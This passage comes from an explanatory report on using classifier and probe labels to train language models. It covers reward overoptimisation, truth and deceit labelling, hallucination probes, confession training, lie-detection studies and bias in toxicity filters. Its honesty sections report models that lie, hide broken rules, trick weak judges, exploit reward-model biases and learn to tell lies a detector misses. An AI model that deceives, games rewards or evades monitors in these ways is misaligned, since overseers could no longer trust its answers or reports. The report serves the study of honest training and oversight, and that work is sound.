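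Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

### Limits on drift and early stopping

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. At any given KL distance, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

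How far a model can safely drift depends on how much the scorer has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the true gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among answers, and p is the chance that a given answer is a candidate for a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further drift can't raise this limit and risks overoptimisation.

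Because of the logarithm, extra data helps little. Even with p = 1, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 5.2 standard deviations, and 3 million allow 5.6. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a curve of this shape explained 97–99% of the variation. The simplified theory assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so the shape of the curve is more useful than the exact limit.

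Developers can also watch for the peak and stop training there. In Yang and colleagues' science experiment, the 8B model with the full rubric reached 67.5% near step 200. By step 600 it had fallen to about 46%, and the version with dropout to about 53%. Stopping at the peak would have helped far more than dropout, although it requires an expensive judge to check the model periodically. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a training environment whose judge has known biases to help test cheaper ways of detecting the turning point, described in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

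Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. In all four main training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three frontier judges gave their highest scores. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no useful warning when that judge was weak. Each setting had only one training run, so the signal may be less dependable than these results suggest.

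## Can classifier labels train a model to be honest?

Honesty is harder to label than harm. Dishonesty depends on what the speaker believes, so it often isn't visible in the text that a classifier reads, whereas insults, refusals and instructions for a weapon are. A label meant for honesty can therefore easily end up measuring something else.

### Truthfulness and honesty

A statement is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. If a receptionist tells a visitor that a museum closes at six, and believes it, the statement is honest even if the museum closes at five.

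| | The museum closes at six | The museum closes at five |
|---|---|---|
| She believes it closes at six | True and honest | False but honest |
| She believes it closes at five | True but dishonest | False and dishonest |

The visitor mostly cares about the columns, while the museum's director, who has to decide whether to trust the receptionist, cares about the rows. Developers of language models care about both, because a model with false beliefs misinforms its users, and a model that conceals what it knows can also hide its mistakes from its developers.

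Truthfulness is easier to test than honesty, because anyone can compare a statement with the evidence. *Truthful AI*, a proposal for standards of truthfulness in AI systems, notes that high standards may need to be verifiable by third parties. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. A model that repeats a misconception fails this test, but the failure doesn't show whether the model believes the misconception or is imitating people who do.

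To study honesty, researchers need a working definition of belief. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. It counts a model as believing something if the model behaves consistently with it in many different contexts. The definition of a lie doesn't require any intention to mislead, so a model that names Toronto when someone asks for a wrong answer about the capital of France has lied, while a model that believes Toronto is the capital has made a mistake. The researchers chose this definition because it covers exactly the falsehoods that a developer could in principle detect with access to the model alone.

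### Why a text rarely shows what its author believed

Suppose two people post the sentence "This supplement cured my back pain". One believes it, and the other sells the supplement and knows it does nothing. The correct labels for deceit are 0 and 1, but a classifier that sees only the sentence must give both posts the same score. If 30% of such posts are lies, the best it can do is give them all 0.3, however much training data it has.

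Human annotators can't see the difference either, so they have to rely on clues such as an exaggerated tone or missing sources. A classifier trained on their labels may therefore learn the style of reliable writing. It would give good scores to deliberate falsehoods written in a careful style, and bad scores to sincere people who write like cranks. The classifiers made a similar mistake when they graded pages as more educational after a rewrite in the style of Wikipedia. If a developer then trains a language model to produce text with good honesty scores, the model may learn only to sound careful.

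Better labels require independent evidence of what the author believes, which is easier to get from a language model than from a person. A developer can ask the model the same question again without any pressure to lie, or put the relevant fact in its prompt and check whether the model's answer contradicts that fact. Neither method works for the billions of web pages that people have written.

### Deceit tags throughout the corpus

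*How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* (Dearnaley, 2023) proposes labelling deceit in the pretraining data. It builds on conditional training, which worked well for toxicity in Korbak and colleagues' experiments. A classifier would find sentences in which the writer deceives or recommends deceit, but not those that warn against it. The developer would tag the beginning and end of each deceitful passage. After pretraining, the software would set the probability of the opening tag to zero, so that the model could never begin a passage it recognises as deceitful.

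The developer could also monitor the tag's probability before the software sets it to zero. A sudden rise would mean that the conversation, or a jailbreak, was pushing the model towards deceit. SafeLM's harm tags later provided a similar signal.

Dearnaley argues that labelling old human text is much easier than catching a very capable AI system in a lie, because the people who wrote it weren't trying to fool the classifier. To save money, a developer could train a small classifier on a strong model's labels, as was done for FineWeb-Edu, or use a cheap classifier with high recall to pick out candidates for an expensive one with high precision.

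Suppose, for illustration, that 500 of 10,000 sentences are deceitful, and the classifier catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It tags 400 deceitful sentences and 475 honest ones, so fewer than half of the tags are correct. Of the 9,125 untagged sentences, 100 are deceitful. A model that reproduced the untagged text perfectly would therefore be deceitful 1.1% of the time instead of 5%. The remaining lies, though, would probably be the more convincing ones, since the classifier missed them.

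Tags also do nothing about sincere errors. Text by someone who believes a conspiracy theory gets no tag, and the model learns from it as before. Fiction causes a different problem, since a character can lie without the author deceiving anybody. Dearnaley suggests separate tags for context, such as fiction or high stakes, because an invention that is creative in a story can be a dangerous error in a medical answer.

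He lists several further difficulties. Developers must name the kinds of bad behaviour in advance and repeat pretraining whenever they change the tags. Skilled attackers could probably still find prompts that the model fails to recognise as leading to deceit. The method teaches the model about human deceit, so it may not cover new kinds of deception that a much more capable system could invent.

Yes-or-no tags also impose sharp cutoffs on things that have no clear boundary, and Dearnaley mentions intensity bands as an optional remedy. His example is anger, which clearly comes in degrees. For deceit, a developer would first have to decide what the bands measure. "Somewhat deceitful" could describe a white lie, a half-truth, or a sentence the classifier is unsure about, and each calls for different treatment.

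### True, false and unknown

Trott, in *Recursion in AI is scary but let's talk solutions*, proposes labeling text for truth instead of deceit. He argues that a model that learns from internet text can't be trusted because much of that text is wrong. People would label some of the text "true" and some "false", and the rest would be labeled "unknown". When the model generates text, the software would keep the label fixed at "true".

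These labels don't depend on anyone's beliefs, so people can check them. "Unknown" means that nobody has checked the text, so a developer who converted the three values to 0, 0.5 and 1 would wrongly mark most of the corpus as half true.

Labelling only part of the text makes the plan practical. At the reading speed used earlier, one person could read 0.1% of a trillion words in about 33 years, so a team of about 33 could read it in one year. Checking the facts would take much longer. Trott expects more capable models to need less help working out what the labels mean.

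The main dispute is whether models would learn what the labels are meant to mean. If the checked "true" texts are mostly textbooks and the "false" ones mostly come from conspiracy forums, the model can predict the labels from style alone. When asked for "true" text, it would then produce errors written like a textbook. Including pairs of passages that differ in a single fact would partly fix this. For example, one passage could say that the Danube flows into the Black Sea and the other that it flows into the Caspian.

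Better examples can't remove a second ambiguity, between "true" and "what the checkers accept as true". The two differ only where the checkers are wrong, and there the labels match what the checkers accept. If the checkers share one of the misconceptions in *TruthfulQA*, the model learns it from the labels. The labels also wouldn't make a model honest in the sense of reporting its own beliefs, because they train it to write what would pass a check.

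A commenter on Trott's post thought that labels for the source and reliability of training data would help a lot but wouldn't solve the whole problem. The commenter suggested sorting a corpus into clusters of similar documents and having a language model describe each cluster, including how factual it seems. During training, the new model would see the description before each document but wouldn't learn to predict the description. Like Trott's labels, these descriptions would apply to whole groups of statements and miss a single error in a good article.

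Neither Trott nor Dearnaley tested his proposal. The experiments that follow are on a smaller scale, and most of them apply labels after pretraining.

### Finding truth labels without people

Trott's expectation that a capable model needs few labels has some support. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label claims as true or false without any correct labels to learn from. Their method looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each one from all the others. The score of a set is

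score = α × sum of log P(label | claim, all other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose the set contains three sums, and the labels are all correct. The pattern is obvious, so the model might predict each label with a probability of 0.9, and the logarithms add up to −0.3. If the labels are mixed up, it might predict each with a probability of 0.4, for a total of −2.7.

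Labelling every claim true would also make the labels easy to predict. The second part of the score helps prevent this by counting contradictions, such as two solutions to the same problem that have different final answers but are both labelled true.

Because trying every combination of labels would take far too long, the search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, correcting any contradictions this causes. It keeps a change that raises the score. It sometimes keeps one that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck with a poor early guess, but does so less often as the search goes on.

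On *TruthfulQA*, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on these labels was as accurate as one trained on the correct labels. The 8-billion-parameter version did moderately worse. Without examples, the pretrained models often did no better than guessing on the study's three benchmarks, so the method brought out an ability they couldn't readily use before.

The researchers also built a test that the method was bound to fail. In each pair of poems, they counted the one containing the word "sun" as better, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method's labels were no better than random. The method can find a concept that is already prominent in the model, but it cannot determine which concept the developer wants.

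This means the model may have found a concept that only resembles truth. *How does an LLM explain it’s unsupervised labelling of TruthfulQA?*, a forum comment, describes using a language model to explain the labels from such an experiment. A contrast between "nuanced" and "exaggerated" answers accounted for much of the pattern. This difference in style can separate true from false answers to questions about popular misconceptions, because the false answer is often more dramatic. Agreement with the benchmark's labels therefore can't show whether a model recognises truth or just cautiously worded claims.

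Wen and colleagues also used the method, which needs no human labels, on answers to users. They used it to label 6,000 comparisons by which answer was more helpful, harmless and honest, trained a reward model on those labels, and had that model label the rest of a set of almost 400,000. The final reward model was correct on 75.0% of a standard test, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels. Each label combined all three qualities, so the result doesn't measure honesty separately.

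### Probes that reward corrections

A classifier can also take a model's internal activity as input instead of its text. These classifiers, called probes, are usually small and rely on information the model has already computed. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact.

They had Google's Gemma 3 12B write long answers to questions about subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims and checked them with web searches. The researchers then trained four probes on Gemini's labels:

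- one finds factual claims in an answer
- one estimates the probability that a claim is a hallucination
- one scores retractions, in which the model withdraws a claim
- one scores corrections, in which it replaces a claim with a true one

When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. The third or fourth probe scored the result. Training multiplied this score by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic, much as OpenAI multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score for GPT-5.

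All the scores were graded and, according to the researchers, well calibrated. The probe for hallucinations had an AUC of 0.94, which means that a randomly chosen hallucination got a higher score than a randomly chosen supported claim 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Running the probes over the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while checking every claim using Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000.

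The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but training the model accounts for only a small part of this.

| System | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Original model, with probes and corrections in the text | about 31% |
| Trained model, with corrections kept outside the text | 31% |
| Trained model, with probes, corrections in the text and the best of 32 attempts | 58% |

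Corrections in the text help most because the model reads them as it writes and makes fewer mistakes in the rest of the answer. This effect accounts for 35 of the 58 percentage points. According to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own summary of the research, the untrained model already gets almost 25 points from it. A user who runs the trained model without the probes gets the 10%.

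The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it didn't improve by saying less. Its results on ten general tests were similar, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU. However, the test is circular in the same way as those that relied on Perspective, because Gemini supplied the probes' training labels and also judged the final results. Gemini can still make errors, though its access to web search makes them less likely.

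The probes also missed many hallucinations, catching only 56% in the final system. The model corrected 22% of the hallucinations it was alerted to, properly retracted 36%, and did neither for the other 42%.

This experiment measured truthfulness, because Gemini checked the claims against evidence from the web and not against Gemma's beliefs. The retractions also measure whether a model can admit an error once a probe has pointed to it. The results still offer some indirect evidence about belief. Out of 256 attempts at a correction, the one the probes rated best succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than the one Gemma itself rated best. Gemma's internal activity evidently contained factual information that its ratings left out.

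### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has trained models to admit their errors without a probe to alert them. After giving its answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it broke any instructions or took unintended shortcuts. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) calls the method an early proof of concept. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI used GPT-5 and added the confession to a quarter of the training steps, while the rest were ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks.

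In one example, the model had to meet a requirement that involved counting. In its answer, it put a number such as "(12)" after each sentence, as if it had counted, but the numbers were wrong. In its confession, it said it had failed to satisfy the counts.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* reports that the model broke a rule and then hid it in 4.4% of stress-test cases. When a weak judge scored the main answers during training, the model learned to trick the judge while its confessions became more accurate. Overoptimisation can therefore make the main answer unreliable while leaving a separate report, such as a confession, usable.

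This measures whether a model admits its errors, not whether its answers are true, since a confession doesn't correct the answer. It also covers only part of honesty, because a model can report only the violations it recognises and so can't confess to a false belief. The 4.4% also excludes false confessions, so a model could reach 0% by confessing to everything.

### Honest examples instead of labels

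Anthropic's study comes closest to measuring whether models report what they believe. Wang and colleagues tested many techniques on models that lie in known situations. They used the public version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 in two of the five situations and specially trained models in the other three.

| Situation | What the model lies about |
|---|---|
| A role in its instructions | A fact that it would normally state correctly, such as whether a politician kept a promise |
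| A harmful purpose | The answer to a multiple-choice question, when the user intends to misuse it |
| A missing password | The solution to a mathematics problem |
| A secret instruction | Whether it is following an encoded instruction |
| A hidden goal | Its learned habit of exploiting the known biases of reward models |

In each situation, the researchers had some evidence that the model could tell that its answers were wrong. For example, Claude answered the multiple-choice questions correctly when the user stated no harmful purpose. The evidence is weaker in the password situation, because a model trained to solve problems badly may no longer be able to recognise its solutions as wrong.

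The techniques had to work without labelled examples from these five situations. This restriction mimics the cases where honesty matters most, when a model has information that its developers can't check.

The most successful technique used no classifier. The researchers fine-tuned the models on conversations in which the instructions encourage deception but the model answers honestly. In one, the instructions tell an automotive adviser to play down serious faults, and the adviser admits this when asked. This training raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt to be honest raised it to 65%. Training on unrelated data, such as code, had a clearly smaller effect, so the gain didn't come simply from the models losing their ability to lie.

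The average covers large differences between situations. The combination reached about 80% or more in three situations but did much worse on the hidden goal, where training on honest examples gave 36% and prompting alone gave 10%. Some of the training conversations resemble the situation with a role in the instructions, so that result tests generalisation less than the others do.

Detecting lies was harder than reducing them. Asking a model whether its earlier statement was false gave an average AUC of 0.82, even though three of the models had been trained to lie. Asking the honesty-trained version instead raised this to 0.88. Probes for truth did badly in early tests, and the researchers stopped working on them. In one comparison, probes that had reached an AUC of 0.96 on a Llama model in earlier research reached only 0.70 on Claude Haiku 3.5. But in the situation with a harmful purpose,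 a feature of the same Haiku model that represents "correct multiple-choice answer" detected every lie. Detectors for particular kinds of lie may therefore work better than a general one.

Most of the self-questioning detectors flagged about 5% of Claude's answers to ordinary questions. If 1% of such answers were lies, at most one flag in five would be right. That is accurate enough for choosing conversations to review, but using the flags as training labels would mostly penalize honest answers. Wang and colleagues mention that developers could use a detector's output as a reward, but they didn't test this.

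### A lie detector among the labellers

Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when a detector influences training in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations. Each has instructions containing several facts, a question about one of those facts, and two answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is no.

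The researchers assumed two kinds of labeller. Cheap ones prefer a deceptive answer because they can't tell that it is false, while expensive ones check and prefer the truth. The detector decides which answers the expensive labellers see. It is a simple probe on the model's internal activity, trained on 5% of the conversations. For the rest, a formula took the place of the labellers, based on these values:

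- 2 for a lie that the detector misses
- 1 for a truthful answer
- −1 for a lie that it catches

With these values, labellers choose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time. Cundy and Gleave put the figure for a detected lie at about 5%, although their formula gives 12%. The model can therefore do best by telling lies that go undetected.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on these labels in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer in each fixed pair more likely and the other less likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question, a reward model trained on the same labels scores them, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GPT-4o then judged how often the trained models were deceptive.

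| Training method | Detector's recall | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying rose abruptly when the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies, and the model then lied in over 85% of its answers. With DPO, lying increased only gradually as the detector caught fewer lies, and it stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

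The values of the three outcomes show that the GRPO models had learned to evade the detector. If a model's lies got caught at the average rate r, the expected value of a lie would be

2 × (1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r

This is less than 1, the value of a truthful answer, whenever recall is above one third. At a recall of 57%, an average lie would be worth 0.29. A model that lied in 93% of its answers must have learned to tell lies that the detector misses more often than average. Cundy and Gleave confirmed that these models almost always evaded the detector.

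GRPO makes it easy for a model to learn which lies succeed, because the model tries several answers and learns which ones score well. With DPO, the model sees only one fixed pair of answers per question, so it learns little about why a lie succeeded. At a classifier recall of 82%, a model that lied as often as the labels preferred lies would lie in 17–23% of its answers, which is close to the DPO model's rate of 15%.

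A strong KL penalty also reduced lying. When the detector's recall was about 68%, a strong penalty kept the GRPO model almost entirely honest, whereas with a weak one about 90% of the model's answers were undetected lies. At 91% recall, the strength of the penalty mattered much less. A better reward model generally led to more lying, because it represented the detector's gaps more accurately.

Lowering the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of truthful answers instead of 0.1% raised its recall from about 68% to 91%. Each false alarm sends a truthful answer to an expensive labeller for an unnecessary check, which gives developers an incentive to keep the 0.1% rate, even though it leads to evasion. Cundy and Gleave recommend a recall above 90%, training on fixed pairs, a strong penalty for drift, and a separate monitor that is not used for labelling.

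The experiments used a single dataset, and the starting models had already learned to be honest. Results showed no clear trend across models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models might help because their lies are easier to detect from their internal activity, but they might also find a detector's gaps from fewer examples.

### Why one probe held up and the other did not

Prasad and colleagues also trained a model with reinforcement learning on probe scores, but their probes worked equally well on the internal activity of the original and the trained model. Goodfire attributes this partly to running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model during training. Training could therefore affect the activity that the probes measured only by changing what the model wrote.

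That can't be the whole explanation, because Cundy and Gleave's detector also used the original model, and the trained model still learned to use wording that the detector missed. A more important difference may be that Cundy and Gleave deliberately rewarded an undetected lie more than the truth. In Goodfire's experiment, a false correction could earn a high reward if a probe misjudged it, but the rewards weren't designed to favour falsehood over truth. Goodfire's success at reducing hallucinations is therefore weak evidence that similar rewards would reduce deception. According to a summary of an interview by Rosa Del Mar (2026), Goodfire would currently avoid using the technique against deception and prefers problems that it can measure, such as hallucinations.

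### What each experiment measured

The experiments differ in what they tested and in how far they depended on a classifier.

| Experiment | What the training used | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Labels that the model can predict from one another | Truthfulness about common misconceptions |
| Prasad and colleagues | Probes trained on Gemini's fact checks | Truthfulness, and admission of error after an alert |
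| OpenAI's confessions | Reports by the model on its own conduct | Admission of broken rules and shortcuts |
| Wang and colleagues | Honest example answers | Honesty about beliefs |
| Cundy and Gleave | A lie detector and simulated labellers | Honesty about facts in the prompt |

Only Cundy and Gleave used a classifier's labels to train for honesty. They could measure the classifier's recall, the share of lies it catches, because they had written the facts and the lies themselves. A developer who wants a model to be honest about its own goals or knowledge has no such list of lies. The developer can measure a classifier's precision by checking the answers it flags, but its recall also depends on the lies that nobody has found.

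## How do the classifier's mistakes carry over into the trained model?

Suppose 1% of the texts in a corpus are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 texts, it flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so only 15% of the flagged texts are harmful. It marks the other 94,150 texts as good, and 100 of these, or 0.11%, are harmful.

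A language model that learned the distribution of the good texts perfectly would therefore write harmful text 0.11% of the time, compared with 1% for a model trained on everything. In a corpus of a trillion words, though, the harmful texts the classifier missed would still total about a billion words.

| Classifier | Flagged texts that are harmful | "Good" texts that are harmful | Harmless texts flagged |
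|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 5% false alarms | 15% | 0.11% | 4,950 |
| 90% recall, 1% false alarms | 48% | 0.10% | 990 |
| 99% recall, 5% false alarms | 17% | 0.01% | 4,950 |

Reducing false alarms triples the precision but leaves the good texts almost as they were. Only higher recall makes them cleaner.

The 0.11% is an average over everything the model writes. The model's response to a particular request depends on which harmful texts the classifier missed.

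### Random errors and blind spots

Some errors are random. If a labeller flips each label with probability e, a text that is harmful with probability p gets the label "harmful" with probability

p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e = (1 − 2e) × p + e

With e = 0.1, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82, 0.3 becomes 0.34, and 0.01 becomes 0.108. The order stays the same as long as e is below 0.5, so a classifier trained on enough of these labels still ranks texts correctly. But a developer who wants to flag every text with at least a 5% chance of harm has to set the threshold at 0.14 instead of 0.05.

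If the developer knows e, perhaps from checking a sample by hand, subtracting e and dividing by 1 − 2e recovers the original probability. Another option is to correct the loss during training:

corrected loss = ((1 − e) × loss for the given label − e × loss for the other label) / (1 − 2e)

This equals the loss for the true label when averaged over the random flips. But dividing by 1 − 2e also magnifies chance variation, fivefold when e is 0.4. The same approach works if the labeller misses harmful texts at one rate and raises false alarms at another, as long as the two rates add to less than 1.

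These corrections help a classifier, which can average over many similar texts. They help much less with a language model that learns to write by imitating the texts marked good, because it still imitates the bad texts that the classifier marked good.

Other errors are systematic. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 harmful texts are politely worded, such as a courteous guide to emptying an elderly relative's bank account. A classifier that misses 10% of harmful texts at random marks about 10 of the polite ones as good. Another classifier might catch every blunt text and miss all 100 polite ones. Both have a recall of 90%, and in both cases 0.11% of the texts marked good are harmful.

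With random misses, 90% of the polite harmful texts still have a "bad" label, so the model learns that such texts are usually unwanted. With the blind spot, all of them have a "good" label, so the model learns that polite harm is acceptable. No formula can correct this error, because nothing in the labels distinguishes these texts from harmless ones, and more labels from the same classifier would repeat it. To find the blind spot, a developer needs someone to check the texts that the classifier did not flag.

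### An audit of SafeLM's public classifier

The classifier that Maini and colleagues released with SafeLM had low precision on real web pages. Minder and colleagues, who used it to choose pages for their reflections, had Claude Opus 4.6 regrade some of the flagged pages. Of 975 pages with the classifier's top score of 5 ("severe"), Claude gave only 2.7% a 5 and gave 61% a 0 or 1, which the researchers count as benign. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, lists of piracy keywords, search engine spam, chemical safety data sheets and source code.

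The classifier's lower scores were also too high. Claude gave a lower grade to 85% of the pages with a score of 3 and 98% of those with a 4. The researchers treated every page with a score of at least 3 as harmful, so the 3s that Claude lowered fell below their threshold. Pages with a score of 3 make up 2.7% of the corpus, and pages with a 4 or a 5 make up 1.0% each. If the samples were representative, Claude's grades put at least 62% of all flagged pages below the threshold.

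Maini and colleagues added toxic texts to the seed set and gave extra weight to harmful examples, which probably contributed to this.

The audit doesn't show how many harmful pages the classifier missed, because both samples came from pages with a score of at least 3. By Claude's grades, the severe pages it flagged make up roughly 0.04% of the corpus. If just one in 2,000 unflagged pages were also severe, the classifier would have missed more than half of all severe pages. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged pages would most likely contain no severe pages, so an auditor would need a much larger sample, or a second classifier to find suspicious pages.

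The closest thing to an estimate comes from Maini and colleagues' own test, in which the classifier had 66% recall at a score of 3. Like the audit, that test used another language model's grades, which may differ from a person's. Neither result applies to the different scorer that labelled SafeLM's training data.

### What a false alarm costs

The cost of these errors depends on what the developer does with the flagged pages.

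| Treatment | Harmless page that the classifier flags | Harmful page that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove flagged pages | The model never learns from it | The model learns it as ordinary text |
| Tag flagged pages | The model learns it as unwanted text | The model learns it as approved text |
| Add a reflection | The model also learns a harmless comment | The page gets no comment |

Removal wastes the most text. A developer could easily replace the 5.5% of tokens that Minder and colleagues' threshold selected, but the losses are uneven. For example, a filter that removes chemical safety data sheets removes the pages that explain how to handle dangerous substances safely.

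Tagging keeps these pages but teaches the model to associate them with harm. If a classifier flagged 80% of safety data sheets, then at SafeLM's tagging rate of 5%, the model would learn to predict the tag with a probability of about 0.04 in text that reads like a safety data sheet. SafeBeam avoids text where the tag is likely, so it would select vaguer answers to questions about handling chemicals. With conditional training, the model would produce fewer pages like these when asked for "good" text.

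Classifier mistakes do the least harm with reflections, which is why Minder and colleagues chose a low threshold. They were already adding reflections to random harmless pages, so false alarms only raised the share of harmless pages above what they had planned. The reflections were also more reliable on harmless pages, where a language model accepted at least 96% of them in a quality check, compared with about 91% on the most harmful pages.

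Another of their experiments suggests that the flagged pages were worth learning from. The researchers trained a small model on the reflections but excluded the flagged pages from the training loss. Its score on ConstitutionEval fell almost to the level of ordinary pretraining. The experiment doesn't show whether the drop came from excluding the false alarms or the truly harmful pages.

### Errors in preference labels

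Many reward models learn from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. A standard version assumes that

P(people prefer A to B) = sigmoid(reward of A − reward of B)

Random flips in these labels shrink the differences between rewards, and large differences shrink most. Suppose people prefer a good answer to a clumsy one 95% of the time, and to a dangerous one 99.9% of the time. The correct reward gaps are 2.9 and 6.9. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the observed preferences are 86% and 89.9%, and the gaps shrink to 1.8 and 2.2. The good answer still gets the highest reward, but the dangerous answer now scores only slightly below the clumsy one, which is a serious problem if the developer wants the reward to reflect severity.

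Real preference labels also have systematic faults. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which researchers have used to train more than 200 models. For the "harmless" part, crowdworkers had tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers and then marked the more harmful answer of each pair. The auditors read about 4,200 of the conversations with the preferred answers and sorted them into three groups:

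- 43.7% were harmful, and the crowdworkers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse.
- 44.5% were unhelpful, for example because the chatbot had misunderstood the question or produced nonsense.
- 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the chatbot refused for a good reason or explained the problem.

The labels therefore ranked the answers correctly, but a model that learns to imitate the preferred answers will still learn mostly from bad examples.

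The auditors trained a classifier on their own annotations to label the rest of the dataset. It correctly labelled 81% of the harmful conversations, 79% of the unhelpful ones and 52% of the acceptable ones. Acceptable conversations are rare, so its overall accuracy would be about 77% despite its poor performance on the only group that a developer would want a model to copy.

Close to half of the conversations the classifier called acceptable were probably harmful or unhelpful, even though it assigned similar shares to the three groups as the auditors had. When a classifier labels as many texts "acceptable" as there really are, it must wrongly accept one text for each acceptable text it misses, so its precision equals its recall. The auditors used these labels only to describe the dataset, but someone who selected training examples with them would get about one bad example for every good one.

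The categories are part of the difficulty. When the auditors annotated 400 conversations a second time, their agreement (Cohen's κ) was only 0.50. For example, one annotator found an answer about Black Lives Matter acceptable, while another found it harmful.

Chehbouni and colleagues then used the dataset to train three older models, chosen because they had no earlier safety training. GPT-2 Large refused almost nothing after training on the helpful part alone. After training on the full dataset, it refused 61% of unsafe requests but also 34% of safe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its answers, up from 0.1%, and many of these answers were apologies for not understanding the question. The researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the apparent gain in safety came from the model learning to respond as if it hadn't understood.

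### Dialects and minority groups

The best-documented errors in toxicity classifiers involve text by or about people from minority groups. Two studies from 2021 showed these errors carrying over into language models.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four methods of reducing toxicity to a medium-sized GPT-2 and measured the model's perplexity (lower is better) on harmless tweets. One method, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity as it generates text, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mention minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

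The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English. Another method raised this ratio to almost 400 at the strongest setting tested. Crowdworkers rated all four methods as worse at staying on topic when the prompts were in African-American English.

Xu and colleagues trace these failures to Civil Comments, the dataset behind the toxicity labels. Crowdworkers who don't know the dialect often mistake it for rudeness. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so these groups' names appear more often in toxic text than elsewhere. A classifier can then lower its training loss by treating the names as signs of toxicity.

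In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found similar damage when they filtered pretraining data. They removed documents whose Perspective scores exceeded a threshold from C4, a large collection of web pages, and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the rest. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

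| Highest score kept | Documents left | After toxic prompts | After other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

The strictest filter removed 78% of the documents, although only 0.6% had a score of 0.5 or more. The resulting model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its accuracy on a test of predicting a passage's last word fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. A toxicity classifier built on the model's internal activity also did slightly worse, with its F1 falling from 0.78 to 0.73.

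Filtering made the models worse at predicting text about every group tested, but more so for some groups than others. Before filtering, the model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, and afterwards it was worse at predicting text about female actors. It had been best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, but filtering worsened those predictions more than it did for any other ethnic group. African-American English made up just 0.07% of C4's documents to begin with, and the model's predictions for that dialect also worsened more than those for white-aligned English.

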